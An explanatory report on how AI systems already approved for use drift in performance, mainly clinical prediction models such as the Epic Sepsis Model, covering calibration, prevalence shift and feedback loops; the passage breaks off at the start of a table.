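# How audited AI systems change after approval: evidence from medicine, credit, recommender systems and language models

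## What does an approval establish, and what can change afterwards?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems help to read medical scans, decide who gets a loan, choose the videos that people see next and answer questions in ordinary language. Somebody normally tests these systems before they go into use. An audit is a test of a system against a stated standard at a stated time, by its maker, its user or an outsider. An approval is the decision to allow the system into use based on such tests. A regulator and then a hospital make that decision in medicine, a bank makes it in lending, and the developer usually makes it for social media platforms and language models. The system may then run for years while its data, its users and often its code change. Drift is any change after approval in how the system behaves or performs, for better or worse. Post-market monitoring is the collection and review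 of evidence about a product once people are using it.

How much an old approval is still worth depends on what the test measured in the first place and on what has moved since.

### The tests before use

Most AI medical devices in the United States reach the market through the Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s 510(k) route, which requires the maker to show "substantial equivalence" to a device already on sale. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, reviewed the public summaries of 691 AI devices and found that 668 had taken this route. The number of test sites was missing from 564 summaries, and the median among the rest was four. Of the 305 summaries that gave the timing of data collection, 252 used only retrospective data. Makers may have given the FDA more information than the public summaries contain,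 but a hospital deciding whether to buy a device has only the summaries to judge by.

Trials on patients are rarer still. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) could link only 34 of 1,357 authorised devices to a registered trial, and only three to a trial that measured outcomes such as survival or serious illness. The search relied on links in the FDA's summaries, so it would have missed a trial that no summary mentioned. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software recommends that makers identify the clinical sites and when the data were collected, report results by patient group and by equipment, and generally test on data from sites that did not supply the development data. It suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate.

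A hospital has to test a product on its own records to learn how well it will work for its own patients. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) advise doing this before any local use, and describe a single external validation as "only a snapshot" of one place, one period and one patient population.

Banks follow a similar routine under different names. According to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), validation generally comes before a model's first use. The Federal Reserve issued this guidance jointly with two other US bank regulators, replacing guidance from 2011. Validators examine the model's assumptions and design, and compare its outputs with actual outcomes. Developers may also run out-of-time tests, in which they build the model on loans from one period and score loans from a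 later one. This imitates future use, but even the later loans predate the bank's approval of the model. The guidance is not binding and does not cover generative AI.

Recommender systems pick the next post or video on a platform, and researchers mostly audit them from outside, by setting up test accounts or recruiting volunteers and recording what the platform shows them. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, can examine their own systems more closely. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) point out in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that internal teams can inspect training data and model internals, and can run safety evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful output), while outside researchers typically see only inputs and outputs. Even with full access, however, a release test covers only one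 version of the model, the prompts the testers thought of and the days on which they ran them, just as a platform audit covers only certain accounts in certain weeks.

### Measures of performance

Medical and credit models usually estimate risk as a number between 0 and 1, and the same few measures recur in tests of them. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, as its running example. ADNEX's developers used data on 5,909 patients from 1999 to 2012. The test data came from 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour.

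AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking ability as the chance that a random patient with the outcome scores higher than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect ranking gives 1, and ADNEX reached 0.91. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave it at 0.91, even though a woman at extreme risk would then appear safe.

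A model is well calibrated if its stated risks match observed frequencies, so that about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk have the outcome. ADNEX did less well on calibration, as the women had 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted. The calibration intercept is ideally 0, and is positive when the risks are too low on average and negative when they are too high. The calibration slope is ideally 1, and is below 1 when the risks are too extreme, meaning too close to 0 and to 1. ADNEX had an intercept of 0.81 and a slope of 0.93, so its risks were too low on average but had about the right spread.

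To act on a risk estimate, people set a threshold. At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX flagged 578 women, and 414 of them had a malignant tumour.

- Sensitivity is the share of cases with the outcome that the model flags: 414 of 434, or 95%.
- Specificity is the share of cases without the outcome that it leaves unflagged: 296 of 460, or 64%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that have the outcome, in other words the share of correct alerts: 414 of 578, or 72%.

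All of these measures depend to some degree on who is in the test. Even AUROC does, because patients who resemble one another are harder to rank. In a study of 104 cardiovascular models that Van Calster and Steyerberg's group cite, the median AUROC fell from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64 in new data. Adjusting for differences between the patients raised it to 0.68, so about a third of the apparent loss came from the new group of patients being more uniform.

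### Expected error and the kinds of drift

Let $x$ stand for the inputs to a model $f$, such as a patient's age and test results, and $y$ for the outcome. A loss $L(f(x),y)$ states how bad the prediction $f(x)$ is when the outcome turns out to be $y$; in the simplest case it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Let $P_t(x,y)$ be the frequency of each combination of inputs and outcome at time $t$. The expected error at time $t$ is the average loss over that distribution:

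$$R_t(f)=\sum_{x,y}P_t(x,y)\,L(f(x),y)$$

An approval test estimates $R_0(f)$ from a sample. The estimate carries over to a later date only as far as $P_t$ still resembles $P_0$.

To see how $P_t$ can change, split it into the mix of inputs and the relation between inputs and outcomes: $P_t(x,y)=P_t(x)\,P_t(y\mid x)$. Write $r_t(x)$ for the average loss among cases with inputs $x$. The change in expected error since approval is then

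$$R_t(f)-R_0(f)=\sum_x \big(P_t(x)-P_0(x)\big)\,r_0(x)+\sum_x P_t(x)\,\big(r_t(x)-r_0(x)\big)$$

If only the mix of inputs changes, which is called covariate shift, the left-hand sum equals the whole change in error. That sum is positive when cases move towards inputs on which the model errs more and negative when they move towards inputs on which it errs less, so covariate shift can improve a system's results. The right-hand sum is nonzero only if $P(y\mid x)$, the relation between inputs and outcomes, changes, which is called concept drift.

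Prevalence shift is described by the opposite factorization, $P_t(x,y)=P_t(y)\,P_t(x\mid y)$. The outcome becomes more or less common, while cases with it look the same as before. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) notes that $P(y\mid x)$ also changes, which is easy to miss because the disease itself stays the same. The probability that a patient with a given set of symptoms is ill depends partly on how common the illness is.

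| Kind of drift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(x)$ | $P(y\mid x)$ | A clinic's patients become younger, while the same findings carry the same risk |
| Prevalence shift | $P(y)$ | $P(x\mid y)$ | An outbreak makes a once rare disease common |
| Concept drift | $P(y\mid x)$ and $P(x\mid y)$ | Neither relation | Doctors come to read a pattern on chest X-rays as COVID-19 where they once read bacterial pneumonia |

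The X-ray case comes from *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), which also calls prevalence shift "label shift" and "prior probability shift". Terminology varies considerably between papers. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) applies "concept drift" to any change in $P(x,y)$. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026), from a working group at the UK medicines regulator, uses "target drift" for a change in $P(y)$ and counts a new alert threshold as concept drift. But a new threshold does not change the patients or their illnesses, so it fits better among changes in how people use a model.

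A real event can also belong to more than one category. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives rising wages as an example of covariate shift in lending. That is right as long as a given income still carries the same risk of default. If prices also rise and the same income buys less, the relation between income and default changes too, which is concept drift. Rotalinti and her co-authors regard working out how much each of several simultaneous causes contributes to a loss of performance as an unsolved problem.

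### A fall in prevalence, worked through

Suppose a hospital uses an alert with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90% for a condition that 6% of its patients develop. Of 10,000 patients, 600 develop the condition, and the alert correctly flags 360 of them. It also wrongly flags 940 of the other 9,400. Of the 1,300 alerts, 360 are correct, or about 28%.

Some years later the prevalence has fallen to 3%. Now 300 patients develop the condition and the alert catches 180. Among the other 9,700 it fires wrongly for 970. Of 1,150 alerts, 180 are correct, or about 16%. With $\pi$ for prevalence, the general formula is

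$$\text{share of correct alerts}=\frac{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi}{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi+(1-\text{specificity})(1-\pi)}$$

Nurses used to find one real case for every 3.6 alerts and now find one for every 6.4. The model has not changed, and measuring its sensitivity, specificity and AUROC again would give the same figures, apart from chance variation.

However, the model is no longer calibrated. The odds of the condition have fallen from 6:94 to 3:97, a ratio of about 0.48, and by Bayes' rule every patient's odds are multiplied by that same ratio. A patient whose findings once meant a 20% risk now has a risk of about 11%, but the screen still shows 20%. Because all the odds shrink by the same proportion, the patients' order by risk stays the same, so AUROC doesn't reveal the problem. If calibration was perfect at approval, the calibration slope stays at 1 and the intercept drops from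 0 to about −0.72, the natural logarithm of that ratio.

The arithmetic assumes that $P(x\mid y)$ does not change, which González and colleagues call difficult to fulfil or verify in practice. If the prevalence had fallen because family doctors were treating the most obvious cases before they reached hospital, the remaining cases would have been harder to detect, and sensitivity would probably have fallen too.

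### Where change comes from

Even when a model stays the same, the conditions in which it is used can change. Populations age, treatments improve and laboratories buy new equipment. In one evaluation that Rotalinti and colleagues describe, a software update to mammography machines slightly changed the images, and the share of women whom an unchanged AI system would have recalled for further tests tripled.

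The provider can also alter the system, by retraining it, replacing it or changing the software around it. If $f_0$ is the version that passed the test and $f_t$ the version now in use, the total change splits into two parts:

$$R_t(f_t)-R_0(f_0)=\big(R_t(f_0)-R_0(f_0)\big)+\big(R_t(f_t)-R_t(f_0)\big)$$

The left-hand bracket is the effect of changes in the world, and the right-hand bracket is the effect of the update. Anyone who still has the old version can measure both by running the two versions on the same recent cases. Outsiders cannot make that comparison when an update is silent, meaning that the provider does not publicly tie it to a named version and date.

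The way people use a system can also change after approval. A hospital may lower the alert threshold to catch more cases, which also produces more false alarms. A bank may apply a model to a kind of loan it wasn't built for, which the Federal Reserve treats as a source of additional risk and a reason to consider further analysis. General-purpose models have a far wider range of uses. Vadlamani and colleagues observe that teachers plan lessons with the same models that software developers use for very different work, so one overall score can hide poor behaviour in one of these uses. What people do with the output can also alter the data later used to judge the model, creating a feedback loop.

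### Drift, missed faults and failed transfer

When a system performs poorly in practice, the fault may have been present at approval rather than caused by later drift. Van Calster and Steyerberg's group discuss a deep learning model for detecting hip fractures that had an AUROC of 0.78 on X-rays set aside at random from the same collection as its training data. When researchers compared fractured and healthy hips from patients of similar age, sex, weight and symptoms, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner model and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52, close to guessing. Much of the model's accuracy seems to have come from the circumstances of the scan. Testing on a random split could not reveal this because the same circumstances were associated with fractures in both the training and test data.

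Recall records offer tentative evidence, on a larger scale, that approval can miss faults. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) counted 182 recall events among 950 AI devices, and 43.4% of the recalls came within a year of clearance. They suggest that the 510(k) process may overlook early failures. Their reading is supported by the fact that a population has little time to change within a year. But the share of early recalls is inflated because devices that the FDA cleared in 2024 could only have had early recalls by the time of the study. Some recalls also concerned physical hazards unrelated to any prediction.

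Another problem is failure to transfer, where a model works well where its developers tested it but badly somewhere else. Researchers developed the Wells score, a checklist for estimating the risk of a blood clot in the leg, using outpatients in secondary care. According to *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records*, it does not adequately rule out clots in primary care, where the mix of patients differs. Performance can vary widely between sites. Van Calster and colleagues (2023) describe a model for predicting COVID-19 deaths that researchers tested in 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. In a new group, the ratio of actual to predicted deaths could plausibly lie between 0.23 and 1.89.

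Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, accordingly separate variation between environments from variation over time within one environment. Their test for degradation compares a performance measure at time $t$ with its value in the validation data, and raises an alarm if it has fallen by more than a set margin. The alarm indicates drift only if both figures come from the same site. Suppose that a vendor measured a model at hospital A in 2019 and a researcher finds a lower figure at hospital B in 2023. With $M$ for the measure,

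$$M_{B,2023}-M_{A,2019}=\big(M_{B,2023}-M_{B,2019}\big)+\big(M_{B,2019}-M_{A,2019}\big)$$

Drift is the difference between the two dates at hospital B, and failed transfer is the difference between the two hospitals in 2019. Without the 2019 figure for hospital B, nobody can say how much of the gap is due to each. So a single poor result at an outside hospital cannot show that a model has decayed. This applies to the well-known result for the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital alert. Identifying a missed fault requires a stricter test on the data from the time of approval, as in the hip fracture study. If that test finds the weakness, the model already had it when it was approved.

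Showing drift therefore requires repeating the same measurement at the same site at two dates, with the same model version, threshold, rules for including patients and definition of the outcome. If a hospital switched to a new edition of the standard disease codes between the two dates, it may be counting two different diseases. The samples must also be large enough. Van Calster and Steyerberg's group cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer outcome category, which means at least about 3,300 patients at a prevalence of 3%. Even then, if sensitivity is 60% and each measurement uses 100 cases, two measurements of an unchanged model can differ by almost 14 percentage points through chance alone.

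## How well do unchanged clinical models hold up in hospitals?

Few hospitals have published repeated measurements of the same model at the same site. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) reports one of the fullest series, which follows four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. The organisation did not change any system's parameters, inputs or alert thresholds during that time, so an update cannot explain any change in the results.

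### Four fixed systems over two years

System A estimates the risk that an inpatient will need intensive care within 24 hours, and ward teams review a list of patients whose risk crosses a threshold. System B warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. System C uses laboratory results and patient records to support diagnosis in outpatient clinics. System D uses measurements from CT and MR scans to estimate the risk of an adverse outcome within 30 days. Each table cell gives the results before launch, in the first six months of use, and in the months after that, in that order.

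| System | AUROC | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: intensive care transfer | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 0.02, −0.18, −0.36 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 0.01, −0.21, −0.41 |
| C: outpatient diagnosis | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | −0.01, −0.09, −0.17 |
| D: outcome after a scan | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 0.00, −0.08, −0.19 |

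All four systems were well calibrated before launch, but their calibration slopes later fell below 1 by more than chance would explain, which means their predicted risks had become too extreme. In the first six months, the slopes of Systems A and B fell by 0.13, while their AUROC, which measures how well they rank patients by risk, fell by only 0.01, within the margin of error. A hospital that tracked only AUROC would have had little reason to suspect a problem during that time.

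What did this mean for a patient? Let $s$ be the risk on the screen and $p$ the risk after correction. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* gives a standard way to make the correction, a straight line whose intercept and slope the analyst estimates together. That paper's formula, with the later figures for System A and a stated risk of 80%, becomes

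$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=-0.36+0.71\times\ln\frac{0.80}{0.20}\approx 0.62$$

and $p$ comes out at about 65%. The same line moves low risks the other way: a stated 5% becomes about 8%. The two scales agree at 22%, and most patients on System A must have been below that, since only about 9% of its cases had the outcome. If the ward had acted at a risk of 10%, patients with a stated risk between 7% and 10% would have belonged on the list without appearing on it.

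However, this translation is valid only if both numbers come from a single line, and Kopanitsa does not say whether they do. Another common method estimates the intercept on its own, with the slope held at 1. *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality* uses it to correct a model whose risks are wrong on average. Under that method, an intercept of −0.36 would mean that System A overstated the odds by a factor of about 1.4 overall, and that a stated 80% meant a real risk even lower than 65%. Under both methods, the highest risks on the screen were too high. For the typical low-risk patient, the two methods imply opposite errors, and the average stated risk in each period would be needed to tell which is right.

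### Missing and late data

Kopanitsa also recorded how often inputs were missing when a model ran, how late the data arrived and which inputs were available. These measures tracked the loss of calibration much more closely than changes in the patients did. In System A, the standardised coefficient was −0.42 for missing inputs and −0.35 for late data, but only −0.05 for patient demographics. A more negative number means a stronger link with a falling slope. In System D, the strongest link was with changes in which inputs were available, at −0.37. When Kopanitsa left out each system in turn, the input measures still explained a further 21% to 28% of the variation in slope, and the patient measures only 5% to 7%.

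The gaps in Systems A and B were mainly in recent vital signs, pending laboratory results, and notes that staff had not finished. These gaps could matter because, if the laboratory takes an hour longer than it used to, the model scores the patient without the result and so uses less information than it did in the test before launch.

But these are correlations across roughly two dozen monthly observations per system, and two series that both drift in one direction will correlate whether or not one causes the other. Kopanitsa's pooled analysis includes a term for time, which removes a steady trend but not other changes that happened together, such as a new records system that both delayed data and changed how doctors recorded diagnoses. The study also had little population change to examine, since the share of System A's cases with the outcome stayed between 8.7% and 9.1%. Kopanitsa therefore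 warns against reading the weak result for demographics as evidence that population change is irrelevant.

### How far the pattern extends

Kopanitsa concludes that calibration consistently deteriorates before ranking ability. System D doesn't fit this pattern well, because its AUROC fell by 0.03 in the first six months, more than any other system's, while its calibration slope of 0.95 was still statistically compatible with 1. A hospital monitoring only the slope would have caught the problem late. System C's loss of ranking ability was so small that it could be due to chance.

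The four systems also ran in one organisation, so they are less independent than they look. If they shared data feeds, one change to those feeds could have affected several of them at once. The organisation anonymised the products, so nobody can check whether the same products had similar problems elsewhere.

Some of the early decline may not be drift. The slope fell by an average of 0.08 across the four systems within three months of launch. Rapid drift could cause this, but so could a sudden drop on the first day if the test records were more complete than the live data. Comparing the first six months of use with the later months avoids this problem because both periods use live data. In that comparison, System A's slope still fell from 0.88 to 0.71. Treatment could explain some of this fall, because successfully treating the patients at the top of System A's list would lower their actual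 risk and make its predictions look too high.

Older studies support the idea that calibration is more fragile than discrimination. Davis and colleagues built several models of kidney injury on 2003 data from US veterans' hospitals, then tested them on patients admitted up to 2012. According to Van Calster and colleagues, AUROC stayed at roughly 0.75 for all the models, whether simple regressions or neural networks, but every model increasingly overestimated the risk. Over that period, the injury fell from 7.7% of admissions to 6.2%. That drop alone would lower a true risk of 20% to about 16.5%.

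EuroSCORE predicts a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. In a series of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland, its average prediction was 5.6% at the start, when 4.1% of patients died, and 7.6% ten years later, when 2.8% died. The patients had become older, which raised the predictions, while the researchers believed that better anaesthesia and surgery had made operations safer. AUROC showed no systematic decline. The model already overstated deaths by more than a third at the start, so only the increase from there to a factor of 2.7 is drift within the series.

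Both studies point to changes in patients and in medical care, whereas Kopanitsa points to the flow of data. Evidence from several places over two decades supports the finding that calibration often deteriorates first, but the evidence that data flow matters more than patients comes, so far, from one organisation.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

The Epic Sepsis Model is the most widely discussed clinical model in this field. Its history is mixed, though people often cite it as a case of decay. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic record software to a large share of US hospitals, released version 1 in 2018. Healthcare Innovation reports that the company had developed it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015.

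Researchers at the University of Michigan tested version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospitalisations from 2018 and 2019 and found an AUROC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed* that Epic's information sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and that Epic disputed the study.

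Much of the gap seems to come from how each side ran its test. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which the Michigan team considered imprecise. The team also discarded scores recorded after a clinician had intervened. Version 1 used antibiotics as an input, and a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so a test that keeps the later scores gives the model credit for the doctor's diagnosis.

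The model had all these weaknesses when hospitals first switched it on, so this is mainly a missed fault. Ageing may also have worsened its performance, because the development data were at least three years old when the model was tested, but the size of that effect is unknown without an earlier measurement at Michigan.

Elsewhere, AUROCs from outside tests of version 1 ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Across nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Yet *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) reports AUROCs of 0.889 in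 intensive care and 0.876 in the emergency department for Epic's commercial alert at one hospital. That study used a different protocol, which counted an alarm as correct if it came 4 to 48 hours before onset and silenced the model for six hours after each alarm. The largest fall in AUROC over time in Kopanitsa's systems was 0.07, so the choice of hospital and test method can matter much more than two years of drift.

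*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared one week of alerts from about three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case with one week from about three weeks after it. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the number of inpatients fell by 35% and those who remained were sicker on average. With the same number of alerts, the fall in patients would have raised the share to only about 14%, but alerts also rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

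The inputs had shifted, but Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy. Alerts could have increased because the model raised more false alarms, or because it was as accurate as before and the hospitals were full of very ill people. Even correct alerts may have been of little use, because many hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis and these patients had a virus.

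Epic released version 2 of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes version 1 as a regression with static coefficients and version 2 as an ensemble of decision trees with local training. The main independent test, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), covered 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Both versions scored the same patients, but only version 2 produced live alerts.

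Version 2 did better than the old model at every site, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84. The comparison may slightly favor version 2, because the study's definition of sepsis depended on doctors ordering cultures and antibiotics, which an alert can prompt them to do. But the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the switch, and the old model's alerts had already been prompting doctors in the same way.

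But the same score meant very different things at different sites. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14, Oregon Health & Science University 29, MetroHealth in Cleveland 35 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many of the cases its own threshold caught. At these thresholds, 13% to 26% of flagged encounters involved sepsis. The test also excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against using the scores in that situation. This removed 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases.

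Wong and colleagues gathered their data straight after launch, over periods from two months to about a year and a half, and reported one result per site. Their results therefore show that the update was an improvement, but do not show how well version 2 performs over time. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using version 2 and more than 100 still had version 1.

### Models that held steady

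Sun, Peng and colleagues (2021) followed a chest X-ray tool for COVID-19 across 12 hospitals in Minnesota. Its AUROC, which measures how well it ranks patients with the disease above those without it, was 0.70 in the first week of use and 0.70 again over weeks 8 to 19. Between those periods, the share of scanned patients who had COVID-19 fell from 20% to 5%, so the share of alerts that were correct probably fell too, even though the tool's AUROC was unchanged.

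The tool's performance was stable, but lower than in earlier tests. Its AUROC had been 0.80 on X-rays from July 2020, before launch, and more than 0.95 on public image collections. It had already fallen to 0.70 by the first week of use, probably because the test differed from real use. In live use the tool scored only patients whose infection was unknown or who had so far tested negative, while the July test included all patients with a confirmed infection. The later results are too imprecise to rule out a modest decline. When Sun and colleagues split them into four successive groups, the AUROCs ranged from 0.66 to 0.74, and the margin of error for the last group ran from 0.65 to 0.83.

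Shashikumar and colleagues built a sepsis model called COMPOSER on patients admitted up to March 2019 and tested it on patients admitted to the same hospital from August 2019 to February 2020. Its AUROC in intensive care was 0.953 on the original test patients and 0.952 on the later ones. In the emergency department, it was 0.945 and 0.940. COMPOSER labels a case "indeterminate" if it looks too unlike the training data, which happened in 14% to 25% of the periods it assessed, and this may have helped keep the results steady. However, the test covered less than a year after training and used old records, so it doesn't show how well the model would work in use on a ward.

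The largest study, *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025), found an apparent decline in the performance of an algorithm called Care Assessment Needs. The US Veterans Health Administration uses it to estimate which of more than five million veterans will be admitted to hospital or die within 90 days. The study found no significant drift between the 2016 and 2018 scores, which were reconstructed because the algorithm went into use only in January 2019. By the 2020 scores, the share of flagged veterans who were admitted or died within 90 days had fallen from 18.3% to 14.3%, which meant about 18,000 more false positives.

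Nearly all of that fall follows from the outcome becoming rarer. The algorithm flags the top 10% of veterans by risk however healthy or ill they are. In the first year, 3.76% of veterans were admitted or died, and it caught 48.4% of them. In the last year the figure was 2.97%. If the algorithm had remained exactly as sensitive, the share of correct flags would have been

$$\frac{0.484\times 2.97\%}{10\%}\approx 14.4\%$$

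which is almost what Kolla and colleagues observed. They also found that removing the inputs that had changed most did not reduce the drift, as one would expect if the cause lay in the outcome. The loss is real for anyone who relies on the flags: the health service uses the high-risk group to track whether very ill veterans receive palliative care, and more of that group are now false positives. But the algorithm had hardly become worse at finding the right people. Hospital admissions may also have fallen partly because people stayed away during the pandemic, in which case fewer admissions would not mean better health.

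### Why 91% is not a failure rate

*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) paired four standard types of machine learning model with 32 datasets and found degradation in 91% of the 128 pairs. This much-quoted figure suggests that stable performance is rare, but people sometimes repeat it as if it meant that nine out of ten AI products decay.

The study contained no deployed products. For each pair, the researchers simulated 20,000 deployments: they picked a random date, trained a model on the year before it and measured its error on data from some later time. They then divided the later error by the error at the time of training,

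$$E_{\text{rel}}(\Delta)=\frac{\text{MSE}(t_0+\Delta)}{\text{MSE}(t_0)}$$

where $t_0$ is the training date, $\Delta$ is the model's age and MSE is the mean squared error. A value of 2 means that the error has doubled. This is a sensible way to study ageing, because it separates the age of a model from the particular date on which someone trained it.

The 91% figure, however, depends on which datasets went into the 128 pairs. Fifteen of the datasets concerned flight delays at US airports and 11 concerned share prices. Only four came from hospitals, and those covered how long patients waited for an examination. Some of the models are particularly poorly suited to share prices. A random forest, one of the four types, predicts by averaging values from its training data, so it cannot predict a price higher than any it was trained on, and a rising market alone will increase its error. Each dataset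 also counts four times, once for each type of model. The 91% includes everything from slow, slight increases in error to sudden collapse, and Vela and colleagues do not say how large a change must be to count as degradation.

Their more useful finding is that the pairs differed widely. Some models kept almost the same error for years, even when the data drifted. On one dataset, a simple linear model remained accurate while a neural network began to fail after about a year. Data drift alone is therefore not proof that a model has deteriorated, and the choice of model affects how long it stays accurate. *High Time for Pathology AI* (Yousef, Attia and colleagues, 2026) cautions that the 91% is not an estimate for AI tools in pathology, and treats degradation as a risk that laboratories should monitor rather than a certainty.

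### Hospitals that have not looked

Nobody knows what share of clinical models in use get worse. Wong and colleagues note in their study of version 2 that hospitals commonly start using sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients. Those hospitals have no baseline for later comparison. The hospitals that do publish tend to be large academic centres with their own data teams. These teams may keep models working longer by noticing when a data feed breaks, but they may also report worse results because they check for problems.

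Publication bias could make unchanged models look either worse or better than they are. A dramatic failure makes a more interesting paper than two years of stable performance. But vendors have little reason to publish a decline, and the teams that reported stable results for COMPOSER and the Minnesota X-ray tool had built those models themselves. Hospitals may also switch off disappointing models without writing about it, which would leave mostly models that performed well enough to keep available for study.

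The studies also provide little evidence about how patients fared. Kopanitsa measured the models' performance, not clinical outcomes, and the test of Epic's version 2 was not designed to detect an effect on deaths. A fall in slope from 1.01 to 0.71 could delay treatment for many people, or it could do no harm because nurses had already stopped trusting the score. To estimate how common deterioration is, researchers would need to repeat the same measurements on a random sample from a list of the models hospitals actually use, and none of these studies started from such a list.

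## How can a model's use alter the data that later judge it?

Doctors use a risk model to prevent the events it predicts. If a high score leads to treatment and the patient stays well, the hospital's records show a high score followed by no event, just as they would if the model had been wrong. The same findings now lead to fewer events, so this feedback loop is a kind of concept drift, caused here by the model itself.

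### How the loop forms

*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of QRISK3, which estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. A high score can lead a doctor to prescribe statins, which lower the risk. If the treated patients' records are then used to train the next version, that version will associate their risk factors with the lowered risk and understate the risk for untreated people who have the same factors.

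In lending, much of the trouble comes from missing outcomes, because a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Suppose a model estimates a 30% default risk for 1,000 applicants whose true risk is 10%, and the bank rejects everyone above 20%. None of them gets a loan, so the bank never sees that most would have repaid, and retraining doesn't correct the error. Retraining tends to correct underestimates of risk, because the bank lends to those applicants and sees who defaults. If the model had estimated 10% for the 1,000 applicants and their true risk was 30%, the bank would have seen about 300 defaults.

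The terms of a loan can also change its outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a bank that charges a high interest rate to an applicant it considers risky. The rate makes default more likely, so the prediction is partly self-fulfilling. Unlike successful treatment, which makes an accurate medical model look wrong, this effect can make an inaccurate credit model look right.

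Users of a recommender system can click only on what it shows them. A video that the model wrongly ranks low gets few views and clicks, so later versions get little evidence that it should rank higher. Recommending something can also produce clicks that reflect little real interest. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a simulation that starts with an unbiased model. Each positive decision raises the chance of a positive response by 20%, and each negative decision lowers it by the same amount. After about 10,000 steps of use and retraining, the model's estimates settled about 0.2 above the true value for one group and 0.2 below it for the other. A test against recorded clicks would not have revealed this, because the model had learned to predict the clicks its own decisions helped to produce.

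### Retraining on treated patients

Suppose a hospital model assigns each of 1,000 patients a 30% risk of deteriorating, and 30% of them would in fact deteriorate without treatment. Doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk of at least 20%, and treatment halves the risk, so 150 patients deteriorate instead of 300. An auditor who compares predictions with outcomes finds that the model predicted twice as many deteriorations as occurred, and might reasonably recommend retraining.

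Retrained on these records, the model predicts a 15% risk for such patients. The next 1,000 similar patients fall below the threshold, so doctors do not treat them, and 300 deteriorate. If the hospital retrains the model on the new records, the prediction returns to 30% and treatment resumes. With each further retraining, the number who deteriorate alternates between 150 and 300, although neither the patients' underlying risk nor the treatment's effect has changed.

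Now suppose that doctors adjust the strength of treatment to the stated risk, $\theta$. They still give full treatment at a stated risk of 30%, and proportionally weaker treatment at lower stated risks. The share of patients who deteriorate is then $r(\theta)=0.30-0.5\,\theta$. The table follows both policies through successive groups of 1,000 similar patients, with the model retrained on the latest group each time.

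| Group | Treatment above a threshold: stated risk, events | Treatment in proportion to risk: stated risk, events |
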